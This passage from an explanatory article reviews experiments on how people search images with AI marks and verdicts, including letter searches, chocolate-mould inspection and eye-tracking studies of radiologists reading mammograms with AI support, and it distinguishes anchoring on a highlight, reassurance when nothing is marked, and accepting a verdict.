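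Other experiments have not found shorter searches. Drew and colleagues found no change in total search time, although some of their displays had several marks, each of which took time to check. In an experiment by Russell and Kunar, people took longer to answer "absent" when a mark surrounded a harmless object than when there was no mark. Most of those data came from sessions where only 2% of displays contained a target, so participants may have learned a different relation between marks and targets.

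### Is stopping early a mistake?

If people find nothing inside a circle, how long they should keep searching depends partly on the chance that a target is elsewhere. In the 2024 experiment, this chance differed between the groups, based on a count over 300 displays.

| | Displays with a T still to find | Displays without a T | Chance of a T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable marks, circle on an L | 25 | 100 | 20% |
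| Unreliable marks, circle on an L | 75 | 100 | 43% |
| No marks | 100 | 200 | 33% |

The general formula is

*P*(target elsewhere) = *b*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Here *b* is the share of images with a target, *h* is the share of those images in which the mark is on the target, and *f* is the share of target-free images that have a mark. The formula assumes that every image with a target has exactly one mark. For the reliable marks, *b* is 1/3, *h* is 3/4 and *f* is 1/2, which gives (1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 1/3), or 20%.

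When a reliable mark contained no T, that was therefore evidence that there was no T at all. The next of the 11 remaining letters had about a 1.8% chance of being the T, compared with 2.9% in the group without marks after a person had rejected one L. Someone who wants to balance misses against time should therefore stop sooner after checking a reliable mark and finding no T.

People also judged these chances fairly well. After the experiment, the researchers asked them how likely it was that a T was somewhere else when the circle was on an L. The average answer was 23% in the group with reliable marks, where the true value was 20%, and 37% in the group with unreliable marks, where it was 43%. The researchers give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all displays with a circle, including those in which the circle was on the T.

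However, people were not simply following the odds. With unreliable marks, an empty circle raised the chance of a T from 33% to 43%, so people with these marks should have searched longer than people without marks. But their "absent" answers took only 0.06 seconds longer, a difference well within chance, and they found almost the same share of Ts. People shortened their search when the odds fell, yet they barely responded when the odds rose. A weaker response would be reasonable because the rise was smaller than the fall, but this does not explain why there was almost none.

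Whether stopping early is a mistake also depends on how much harm a miss does. Over 300 displays, reliable marks led to about 20 more finds when they were in the right place and about five more misses when they were in the wrong place. That is a good result for an online volunteer who wants to finish the session. A radiologist with the same habit saves about a second per image but sometimes misses a cancer she would otherwise have found. Moher's group points out that people could have searched the rest of the display as thoroughly as the other groups of participants did and lost little except time. Searching less is an adjustment in the right direction, but it becomes a mistake when a miss is much worse than a few more seconds of searching.

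The experiment's design could have shortened response times. In both groups with marks, displays without a circle never contained a T, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have answered "absent" immediately when there was no circle. The researchers chose this design to obtain more displays with misplaced marks.

Few people seem to have noticed that displays without a circle never contained a T. The group with unreliable marks cleared these displays no faster than the group that never saw marks. The group with reliable marks was faster, but still took 3.53 seconds, compared with 3.28 seconds when there was a circle. When asked how often a display without a circle contained a T, people with reliable marks guessed 18% on average and those with unreliable marks guessed 27%.

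Some people may still have noticed part of the pattern, since 18% is well below the one-third of all displays that contained a T. Noticing it may have encouraged them to stop sooner on displays without a circle, where much of the early quitting took place. Compared with people who had no marks, the group with reliable marks answered "absent" 1.17 seconds sooner when there was a circle and 0.85 seconds sooner when there was not. Roughly three-quarters of the effect was therefore a general habit of stopping sooner. The pattern cannot explain why people were even faster when a circle was present, because noticing it would have sped up answers on displays without one.

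If the general habit also develops at work, people used to a reliable AI might search unmarked images less thoroughly too. The experiment could not show whether this leads to misses, because its unmarked displays contained no Ts.

The change appeared within the first 30 displays of the main experiment, which followed 50 practice displays with feedback. People with reliable marks already found only 48% of the Ts that the circle had missed, while the group without marks found 65% of Ts. When there was a circle, people with reliable marks took 3.4 seconds to answer "absent", compared with 4.9 seconds for the group without marks. The researchers had not planned to analyze these displays separately, and the result rests on few displays.

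### Finding a target and rejecting a mark

People can also miss a target because they have already found another one. For example, a radiologist might notice a broken rib on a chest X-ray and overlook a small tumour in the same image. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", and Berbaum and others have studied it in chest X-rays. The name implies that radiologists stop because they are satisfied with their first find. Psychologists such as Adamo, Cain and Mitroff use the term "subsequent search misses", which does not assume a cause.

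Stopping too soon is only one possible reason people miss a second target. Finding the first may also prepare them to see more of the same kind of thing, so that a radiologist who has found a fracture looks for more fractures. A third explanation, resource depletion, is that the first find continues to occupy attention or memory. The person keeps searching but is less able to recognise the second target when they look at it.

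Once a radiologist has found one abnormality, the patient will probably have further tests, even if the radiologist misses something else. But a radiologist who has only rejected a mark still doesn't know whether the image is abnormal. If she stops there and misses the only tumour, she clears the image and the patient goes home.

An empty mark from a reliable system makes a target elsewhere less likely, while a find may make one more likely, since a cancer that has spread to the lungs often produces several nodules. Based on these odds alone, stopping after a find can be harder to justify than stopping after an empty mark. The radiologist also has to remember a finding to report it, but she can forget a harmless spot.

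The two kinds of error can overlap when an image has two tumours and the AI marks only one. The radiologist confirms the marked tumour and misses the other. Either the mark or finding the first tumour may have drawn her attention away from the second, and the miss alone does not show which. The letter experiments cannot separate these causes because their displays never contained more than one T. Finding something inside a circle does not seem to explain why Krupinski's residents missed tumours outside it, since they missed them just as often when they had reported nothing inside.

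### What the explanations predict

Early quitting, redistribution of a fixed amount of time, and resource depletion would all make people miss more unmarked targets, but they should affect response time and coverage differently. If an empty mark makes people quit early, they should clear target-free images faster and look at less of them. If people redistribute a fixed amount of time, their total time should not change. If the mark uses up attention or memory, they may search for just as long and look at just as much of the image, but fail to recognise targets they look at.

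People answered "absent" sooner in the 2024 experiment, which suggests that they quit early rather than searching for a fixed amount of time. But Moher's group did not record eye movements in that experiment, so it is unclear whether people checked fewer letters or spent less time on each. In the eye-tracking experiment with the red bar, people searched less and also failed to recognise the target more often. Early quitting and resource depletion may therefore both contribute, at least when the conspicuous object is irrelevant. To find out whether the same is true of AI marks, researchers would have to record eye movements while people search with reliable and unreliable ones.

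| | Time to clear a target-free image with a mark | Coverage outside the mark | Misses of unmarked targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early quitting | Shorter | Lower, because the search ends sooner | More, mostly targets the person never looked at |
| Redistribution of a fixed time | Unchanged | Lower, because the mark takes up part of the time | More, mostly targets the person never looked at or passed over quickly |
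| Resource depletion | Unchanged or longer | Roughly unchanged | More, mostly targets the person looked at without recognising them |

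## Checking a location and trusting a verdict

In the letter experiments, the simulated AI only pointed at things. Many real systems also give a verdict on the whole image, such as "faulty" or "probably cancer", so people have more than one thing to rely on. A radiologist who clears a mammogram with a cancer in it, after seeing the AI's output, could have made any of three errors:

- **Accepting a verdict:** The AI classed the mammogram as normal. She believed it and barely looked for herself.
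- **Reassurance by absence:** The AI marked nothing. She knew that it usually marks cancers, took the lack of marks as a sign that there were none, and searched less carefully.
- **Anchoring on a highlight:** The AI marked a harmless spot. She checked it and correctly dismissed it, but then searched the rest of the mammogram less carefully.

Accepting a verdict and reassurance by absence are both forms of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight. Anchoring on a highlight doesn't fit that description well, because the radiologist checked what the AI had marked and disagreed with it. Telling her to trust the AI less may not help, since she has already decided it was wrong.

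The difference matters most when the AI's verdict is right but its mark is in the wrong place. Suppose an AI correctly classifies an image as faulty but draws a box around an intact part. Somebody who accepts verdicts without checking will correctly answer "faulty", while somebody who anchors on the highlight will see no fault in the box, look around briefly and overrule the correct verdict by answering "okay".

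### Boxes on chocolate

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested this case directly. In each of two experiments, 30 people from a university participant pool in Dresden played quality inspectors in a chocolate factory. They looked at images of a mould that held 81 chocolate bars in three rows, and decided whether any bar had a small fault. Before each image, they saw the AI's verdict on the chocolate, faulty or okay, for 1.5 seconds. They then had five seconds to search the image and answer.

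In one half of the experiment, participants got only this verdict. In the other half, a red box also appeared on the mould whenever the verdict was "faulty". All participants did both halves, and half of them started with the boxes. For every image that one participant saw with a box, another saw the same fault in the same place without one, so the faults were equally hard to find in both conditions.

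The researchers simulated the AI by writing the verdicts and placing the boxes themselves, which let them control how often each was wrong. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was or suggest how to search.

A system can give a correct verdict but put the box in the wrong place, because the verdict and the box often come from different software. One program classifies the image, and another estimates which parts of the image influenced the classification. Müller and her co-authors call the second kind "explainable AI". Different programs of this kind can highlight very different regions for the same classifier, so a highlight can miss a fault that the classifier detected.

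Using chocolate also simplifies the task. An X-ray contains many harmless shadows that resemble tumours, but any irregularity in these moulds was a fault. The hard part was finding the fault rather than judging it, so the results mostly reflect how people searched.

The first experiment used six kinds of fault, and participants missed about 4% of the air bubbles and nuts but 45% of the fractures. Each half had only nine images with a misplaced box. Participants also inspected some moulds without AI in between, which may have encouraged them to rely on themselves. The second experiment is the better test because the researchers kept only the fractures, made all the bars look alike, dropped the unaided moulds and raised the number of images in each half from 90 to 150.

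| Images in experiment 2 | Number in each half | Verdict | Box, when shown | Errors with verdict alone | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, correctly marked | 70 | "Faulty" | On the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault, misplaced box | 15 | "Faulty" | On an intact area | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault, missed by the AI | 15 | "Okay" | None | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, false alarm | 15 | "Faulty" | On an intact area | 9.5% | 6.7% |
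| No fault, correct verdict | 35 | "Okay" | None | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the first two rows show a statistically significant difference between the conditions. Errors almost disappeared when the box was correct and nearly doubled when it was misplaced. Because correct boxes were much more common, the boxes cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

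The first experiment produced the same pattern with smaller differences. Correct boxes reduced errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and misplaced boxes raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%. Boxes probably had a larger effect in the second experiment because the faults were harder to find, so people gained more from a correct box and were less likely to notice a fault outside a misplaced one.

### Where the inspectors looked

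The eye-tracking data show why participants missed more faults. In the second experiment, they looked at the rest of the mould for an average of 1.6 seconds when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when the same images had no box. They looked at the fault in 53.6% of images with a misplaced box, compared with 74.9% without a box. In the first experiment, time on the rest of the mould fell from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds, and participants looked at the fault in 75.5% of images, down from 85.8%.

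The rise in errors closely matches the fall in looks at the fault. In the second experiment, misplaced boxes raised the error rate by 24.8 percentage points and reduced looks at the fault by 21.3 points. In the first, errors rose by 10.2 points and looks fell by 10.3. Most of the extra misses therefore seem to be search errors, in which the eyes never reach the fault. But these are averages, so they do not prove that the extra errors occurred on the same images as the missing looks.

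The researchers also used a strict definition of looking at the fault. A fixation had to land inside a square 1.8° wide around it, while Kundel and Nodine counted any fixation within 2.8° of a nodule. Some participants may have noticed a fault while looking just outside the square.

Even so, these results connect gaze to missed targets better than Drew and colleagues' letter experiments, in which people missed many more unmarked Ts although their coverage hardly changed. Müller's team measured whether people looked at the fault itself, rather than inferring this from the total area people covered.

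The response times are harder to interpret. A misplaced box did not significantly change them in either experiment. Participants in the second experiment took 2.9 seconds with the box and 3.1 seconds without it, while those in the first took slightly longer with the box. Taken alone, these times suggest that people searched for a fixed period and spent part of it on the box.

But on images with no fault, participants answered in 3.1 seconds when there was a box and 4.1 seconds when there wasn't, and the time they spent on the rest of the mould fell from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds. If they had searched for a fixed time, the total would not have changed, so the shorter time fits early quitting. The one-second difference is close to the 1.2 seconds that people with reliable circles saved in the 2024 letter experiment.

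The two results are compatible because searches can end in different ways. Many searches of images with a fault end when the person finds it, and checking an empty box first can delay this. When there is no fault, the search lasts until the person gives up, so response times on fault-free images are a better measure of when people quit. The five-second limit may have hidden part of the difference, since people without a box took more than four seconds on average.

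People still spent 1.6 seconds on the rest of the mould, enough for about five or six fixations, so it would be an overstatement to say that they stopped searching once they had checked the box. The researchers also sorted each participant's answers by where the person had looked. Few of the "okay" answers came from people who had not looked outside the box, although such answers were more common in the second experiment than in the first. A single look elsewhere counted as searching, so this classification cannot show how thorough a search was.

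Participants differed widely in how long they searched. A few barely looked outside the box, a few searched extensively, and most fell in between, with no clear divide between people who relied on the box and people who ignored it. Most people searched, even though the average time fell from 2.6 to 1.6 seconds.

### Overruling a correct verdict

When the box was misplaced, the AI's "faulty" verdict was correct, but participants in the second experiment answered "okay" 54.1% of the time. Whether this was unreasonable depends on how likely a fault still was after they had found none in the box, which can be calculated from the number of images of each type.

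Of the 150 images in each half, 100 came with a "faulty" verdict, and 85 of those contained a fault, so the verdict alone meant an 85% chance of a fault. In 30 of the 100, the box was on an intact area, but 15 of those 30 images had a fault somewhere else, so the chance of a fault was still 50% when the box contained none.

| What the participant knows | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| Only how common faults are | 67% |
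| The verdict is "faulty" | 85% |
| The verdict is "faulty" and the box is empty | 50% |
| The verdict is "okay" | 30% |

An empty box was thus evidence against the verdict, but a fault was still considerably more likely after an empty box than after an "okay" verdict. Participants nevertheless missed similar shares of the faults in both cases, 54.1% when the box was misplaced and 50.9% when the AI had classed the chocolate as okay. As Müller and colleagues point out, a misplaced box was therefore no worse than the AI missing the fault. It was worse than a correct verdict without a box, because people lost the benefit of having been told that a fault was there.

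The case for stopping early is weaker here than in the letter experiment. When a reliable circle was on an L, there was only a 20% chance of a T elsewhere, so someone who immediately answered "absent" would have been right 80% of the time. Someone who answered "okay" immediately after checking an empty box on the chocolate would have been right only half the time.

Searching somewhat less was still reasonable for people who wanted to save time. With 80 bars left to search, an empty box reduced the chance of a fault on any one bar from about 1.1% to 0.6%. This drop of about 40% was almost the same as in the other experiment, where the chance per letter fell from 2.9% to 1.8%. Each further look became less likely to find a fault, but the chance of a fault somewhere in the mould remained high.

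Participants did not need a misplaced box to overrule correct verdicts. They often did so when they had only the verdict, searched for the fault and could not find it. Applying the error rates to the number of images gives the approximate number of errors for every 100 "faulty" verdicts:

| Errors per 100 "faulty" verdicts | Verdict alone | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict overruled, images with a correct box | 22.9 | 1.3 |
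| Correct verdict overruled, images with a misplaced box | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Wrong verdict accepted | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| All errors | 28.7 | 10.4 |

The boxes reduced the number of correct verdicts that participants overruled from about 27 to nine. Without boxes, most of these errors occurred on images where a box would have been on the fault, but with boxes, nearly all occurred on images where the box was misplaced.

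A participant who agreed with every "faulty" verdict without looking would have made 15 errors per 100, about half as many as people made with the verdict alone but more than they made with the boxes. When people with the verdict alone answered "okay" to a "faulty" verdict, they were wrong two-thirds of the time. They put too much trust in not finding a fault, given how hard the faults were to see, but they could not have known this because the researchers had not told them how accurate the AI was.

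Müller's team gives another example of why an empty highlight need not discredit a verdict. Suppose an AI classifies a picture as a dog but highlights the grass. Most people would look at the dog and conclude that something was wrong with the highlight, rather than that the picture shows some other animal.

People may have reacted differently to the chocolate because they did not know a correct verdict could come with a wrong highlight, or because searching 80 bars takes much more effort than recognising a dog. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters because training could correct the misunderstanding but might not change the behaviour of people who are saving effort.

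The 50% figure also depends on how common faults were. Two-thirds of the images had one, far more than in most inspection jobs. If only 1% of moulds were faulty and the AI performed as it did here, a "faulty" verdict would mean a 2.8% chance of a fault, and an empty box would reduce this to 0.5%. An inspector who then answered "okay" would nearly always be right, though the remaining risk could justify more searching if a missed fault were dangerous.

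### Reassurance when nothing is marked

Participants in the chocolate experiments also saw images without a box. When the verdict was "okay", these images looked the same in both halves of the experiment, so any difference in behaviour must have come from knowing that the AI could draw boxes in one half.

This knowledge had a small effect. In the half with boxes, participants cleared fault-free moulds about 0.3 seconds sooner in the first experiment and 0.2 seconds sooner in the second. Müller and colleagues suggest that the absence of a box reassured them. If so, participants should also have missed more of the faults that the AI had missed. The error rate on those images rose from 43.1% to 50.9%, but the difference was not significant, and participants looked at the fault about equally often in both halves (68.4% and 68.9%).

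The researchers attribute this to people finding about half of these faults before reassurance could shorten the search. People searched fault-free moulds for more than 0.75 seconds longer, so reassurance could save more time there. The "okay" verdict had also already indicated that there was no fault, so the missing box may have added very little. Reassurance by absence should be easier to detect when an AI gives no output unless it detects a possible target, because the lack of output is then the only sign that it found nothing.

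Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared such silence with an explicit all-clear. Across four experiments, 152 people with no training in radiology each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had inserted. The simulated AI displayed a message beside the mammogram but gave no location.

| Experiment | Message when the AI suspected a cancer | Message when it did not |
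|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

The AI was right about two-thirds of the mammograms in every experiment. It raised an alarm for 20 of the 30 mammograms with cancer and 90 of the 270 without. The chance of cancer was therefore 18% after an alarm (20 out of 110) and 5% without one (10 out of 190). The absence of an alarm and an explicit all-clear provided the same evidence, so a consistent participant would have responded to both the same way.

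Participants instead seemed to find the explicit all-clear more reassuring. Over the four experiments, they missed more cancers when the AI had not flagged cancer than when it had. This gap was wider in the experiments with an all-clear, where they also missed more cancers overall. Participants missed the fewest cancers with the system that displayed "Cancer Present" and otherwise displayed nothing, and they raised no more false alarms with it than with the others.

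This comparison is less secure because participants in the second experiment missed more cancers when the message was "Cancer Likely" than when there was no message, a result Patterson and Kunar could not explain. This was one of the two experiments with silence, so the result helped narrow the average gap for silence. The four experiments also had no group that searched without AI, so they cannot show whether silence made people miss cancers they would otherwise have found or alarms helped them find more.

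Some heatmaps explicitly mark parts of an image as clear. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, the heatmaps used green for regions where the AI expected no cancer, yellow for a low probability and red for a high one. A senior radiologist drew these heatmaps for the study. A green region gives the radiologist a reason to search that area less, even if she never checks the red one. The green marking could therefore cause misses that look like the result of anchoring on the red region.

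### Relying on a verdict without a location

False alarms from the AI in Patterson and Kunar's experiments also led participants to report cancers that were not there more often than when the AI raised no false alarm. The AI's message marked no spot on the mammogram, so it could not have narrowed their attention to one. It could only change how they searched the whole image or how much evidence they needed before reporting a cancer.

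Experienced professionals also follow incorrect verdicts. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that runs from normal or benign findings to suspected cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

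| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct rating, correct suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports the radiologists' years of experience. All three groups did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, including radiologists with 15 years of practice. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Accepting a verdict can lead to false alarms as well as misses, whereas neglecting the rest of an image after checking a mark leads only to misses.

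The researchers measured the drop by comparing readings with correct AI suggestions to readings with wrong ones, so the table does not show how the same radiologists would have rated these mammograms without AI. A wrong category is also not necessarily a missed cancer, because two neighbouring categories may both be benign. The first ten suggestions were correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the AI.

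The experiment did not entirely remove location information, either. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* includes an image of the software with a heatmap that users could switch on and off. A radiologist who followed the AI's wrong category may have accepted it without checking, or may have looked at the highlighted region and been persuaded. The ratings alone don't show which happened.

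An AI mark can persuade people because it carries a judgement as well as a location. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested this with nine readers and 20 brain scans, some of which had an AI mark on a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers gave those scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the mark. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the mark.

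The inexperienced readers had looked at a marked spot and accepted the AI's judgement of it. Participants in the chocolate experiments rarely did this. Boxes on intact areas did not make them report more faults, probably because an intact bar looks nothing like a fractured one. A slightly bulging blood vessel can look much like a small aneurysm, and a reader who is unsure has more reason to defer to the AI. A mark may therefore lead people to accept the AI's judgement when the marked region is ambiguous, and to neglect the rest of the image when that region is obviously harmless.

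### A wrong verdict with a heatmap

A 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, tested an AI's verdicts on mammograms with and without heatmaps showing location. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read the examinations first unaided, then with the AI's suggested categories, and finally with both the suggestions and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists.

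Each radiologist saw the suggestion before deciding in some cases, and only after an initial reading in others. In the first group, the researchers looked for unquestioning acceptance. In the second, they counted how often radiologists changed a correct reading to match a wrong suggestion.

| Altered suggestions | Suggestion alone | Suggestion and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first, and followed | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
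| Shown second, and correct reading changed | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Pesapane's team calls the second error anchoring-related revision bias. It concerns a change of opinion about a category, unlike anchoring on a highlight, which concerns where people search.

With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong suggestions about half as often, whereas in the chocolate experiments, misplaced boxes led people to reject correct verdicts. People may judge a verdict by the location that comes with it, which would explain both results. In the mammography study, the researchers had altered the verdict but presumably left the heatmap as the AI produced it. A radiologist who saw a strong suggestion beside a weak or harmless-looking highlight therefore had a reason to doubt the suggestion. If this explanation is correct, a highlight improves decisions when its location is more reliable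 than the verdict and harms them when the verdict is more reliable.

Familiarity and practice may explain part of the halving, because the readings with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists had already seen the same mammograms twice and had more experience with the AI. Six radiologists are too few to give reliable figures for each level of experience. The study is evidence that heatmaps can reduce unquestioning acceptance of the AI's verdicts. It does not show whether heatmaps also made the radiologists neglect the rest of the image, because the reported results do not include eye movements or the detection of cancers outside the highlighted regions.

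### Telling the errors apart

A missed target can result from any of the three errors, so researchers need other measurements and suitable images to identify the cause.

| Error | Images to use | What to measure | Result that identifies the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a verdict | Some with wrong verdicts, some with correct verdicts and misplaced highlights | Answers and time spent looking | The person agrees with both kinds of verdict after very little looking |
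| Reassurance by absence | Unmarked images, shown with and without an AI that normally marks targets | Search time and misses | The person searches less and misses more when the AI is in use |
| Anchoring on a highlight | Images with an unmarked target, shown with and without a mark elsewhere | Time inside and outside the mark, and whether the eyes reach the target | The person inspects the mark, searches the rest less and misses more targets |

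A common way to score automation bias is to count how often people agree with the AI's wrong verdicts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted a response as automation bias if a trainee doctor chose the same wrong category or treatment plan as the AI. That works for a study of verdicts, but it would miss the errors in the chocolate experiments. When a misplaced box led someone to answer "okay", the AI's verdict was correct and the person disagreed with it.

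Eye tracking can show whether a person looked beyond the mark. RSNA reports that Dratsch's team planned to use it next, and Taib, Partridge and colleagues have since tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers who received incorrect AI suggestions (*Automation bias in action*). A cheaper method is to hide the highlight until the user asks for it. In the pilot study with coloured heatmaps, the software recorded how soon, how often and for how long each participant opened them. Someone who follows a verdict without opening the heatmap has not checked the AI's location, though they may have searched the mammogram for themselves. Opening the heatmap doesn't show that they looked at the highlighted region, and the log doesn't record how they searched the rest of the mammogram.

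Researchers can also ask people why they changed their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that when radiology residents changed a category after seeing the AI's output, their reasons were fairly evenly divided. Some said the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, some said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, and others gave a different or unclear reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. These answers help to distinguish people who used a location the AI highlighted from people who accepted its verdict. They are of little use for finding out whether someone neglected their search, because people remember poorly where they have looked.

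## What happens when doctors read with AI marks

In the experiments described so far, most of the people who missed targets outside a mark were students or online volunteers. Doctors who screen mammograms might resist the effect, because they know where cancers usually appear and how much harm a missed cancer can do. They might also be more prone to it, because they read thousands of images a year, nearly all of them normal, and get used to moving on quickly.

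Older research on CAD did not settle the question. Klein and other researchers found that marks improved performance but also reduced eye movements and shortened the search, much as marks had reduced coverage in Drew and colleagues' letter experiments. In *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis from Nijmegen in the Netherlands, Gommers (2026) notes that most of these studies used older software or observers who were not radiologists. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, blames the disappointing results of CAD in American screening partly on how radiologists read with it. Three recent studies tracked doctors' eyes as they read with AI, two with mammograms and one with chest X-rays.

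### Twelve radiologists and an accurate AI

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists. Each read 150 mammograms, 75 of them with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least 52 days later. The radiologists had a median of 12 years' experience and typically read about 11,000 screening examinations a year. The AI was Transpara, a commercial product.

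Transpara gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100, and the highest score puts the whole examination into one of four risk categories, from low (below 40) to very high (80 or more). The radiologists saw the category as soon as they opened an examination, but had to click a button to see the marks. They rated their suspicion on a sliding scale and separately decided whether to recall the woman.

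| | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (area under the ROC curve) | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time until the first look at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |

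With AI, the radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast but were better at telling cancers from normal tissue. Coverage was much lower than the roughly 40% in the letter experiments. Gommers attributes this to the monitor, which was 71 cm wide and showed four images at once, two of each breast.

AI may have raised sensitivity even though the difference was not statistically significant, as the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 11.4. Individual radiologists changed in opposite directions. One who had cleared 99% of the cancer-free women without AI cleared only 83% with it, but recalled 91% of the cancers instead of 76%. Another cleared 95% of the cancer-free women with AI instead of 76%, but lost three percentage points of sensitivity. Such changes partly cancel out in the averages. They affect the area under the ROC curve less, because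 it depends on how each radiologist ranked the examinations, not on their threshold for recall.

If the narrower search had done harm, the radiologists should have made more search errors, in which the eyes never reach the cancer. The researchers sorted the misses much as Kundel and Nodine had, but with a cut-off of one second between recognition and decision errors. Applying their percentages to the number of misses gives these approximate counts, out of 900 readings of mammograms with cancer:

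| Type of miss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition error | 50 | 24 |
| Decision error | 94 | 81 |
| Total | 165 | 115 |

Search errors fell by about half, but the numbers are small and the change in search errors as a share of all misses was not significant. The radiologist whose coverage dropped the most, from 16.3% to 11.1%, recalled ten more of the 75 cancers with AI than without it.

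### Why the narrower search did no measured harm

The most likely reason is that the AI was seldom wrong about these mammograms. On its own it scored 0.99 on the ROC measure, higher than the radiologists did even with its help. It put 59 of the 75 cancers in the very high category and none in the low one. The regions it left unmarked, which radiologists looked at less, therefore rarely contained a cancer. This study was very unlikely to detect anchoring on a highlight, because anchoring causes a miss only when the mark is in the wrong place.

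The AI's highest score could belong to a harmless region, so a high category does not prove that the AI had marked the cancer. But accuracy also improved by 0.03 when the researchers gave credit only to radiologists who pointed to the right location. The radiologists were therefore finding more cancers, not just copying the AI's category.

The AI placed four cancers in only an intermediate category. The 12 radiologists recalled them in 22 of 48 readings without AI and in 19 of 48 with it. One was an ill-defined mass in the left breast of a 50-year-old woman, whom eight radiologists recalled without AI and four with it. These differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the radiologists may have judged the mass harmless because of its modest score, which would mean they accepted the AI's assessment rather than failed to search the image.

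The categories influenced how long the radiologists searched. With AI, they took less time on low-risk examinations (20.1 seconds, compared with 25.1 without it) and more time on medium-high-risk ones (47.2 seconds, compared with 36.7). In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers explains that low scores probably reassured the radiologists, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. The reassurance was safe here because no cancer was in the low category. Because search times changed in opposite directions, the unchanged average doesn't support the idea that people do a fixed amount of searching on each image.

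The researchers also found that coverage fell from 7.5% before the radiologists clicked for the marks to 4.7% afterward. They conclude that the radiologists first searched on their own, then concentrated on the marked regions, and that hiding the marks at first helped preserve that initial search. This would explain why the radiologists did not reach the cancers sooner with AI.

The comparison is weak evidence that the marks narrowed the search, because the radiologists had already looked over the mammogram before they clicked and had less reason to look over it again. They also may not have searched as fully as usual before clicking, since they covered 7.5%, well below the 11.1% they covered without AI. They may have cut their search short because the marks were only a click away, or because they had already learned enough from the risk category.

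A technical fault hid the marks on two normal examinations and displayed the wrong category on five others. Leaving out all seven did not change the results.

### When the AI is wrong

Gommers describes a follow-up in which nine Dutch screening radiologists read another 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. To show the radiologists more of the AI's mistakes, her team deliberately included many mammograms that Transpara had got wrong. Each radiologist read all of them without AI, with AI marks shown on request, and with AI marks shown from the start.

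| Area under the ROC curve | No AI | Marks on request | Marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations the AI got right | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Examinations the AI got wrong | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen cancer-free mammogram. A value of 0.383 is worse than guessing because the researchers chose cancers that the AI had rated harmless and normal breasts that it had rated suspicious, and many looked the same way to the radiologists. They put such a pair in the wrong order about 62% of the time without AI and 77% to 79% of the time with it.

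The same nine radiologists therefore did better or worse with AI depending on whether it was right. Pesapane compares two studies published a week apart in the summer of 2026, one in which AI helped general radiologists approach the detection rate of breast specialists and one in which it made readers miss cancers. He argues that the human reader explains the difference between their results. Gommers's results suggest a simpler explanation, that the two studies differed in their mix of correct and incorrect AI output.

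This follow-up still did not test whether radiologists anchor on a highlight. Transpara marked any region that scored at least 43, and the researchers counted a cancer as an AI error only if the highest score in the examination was below 43. Every cancer in the AI-error group therefore came with no marks and a low-risk category. A radiologist who overlooked one had accepted that category or felt reassured by the absence of marks.

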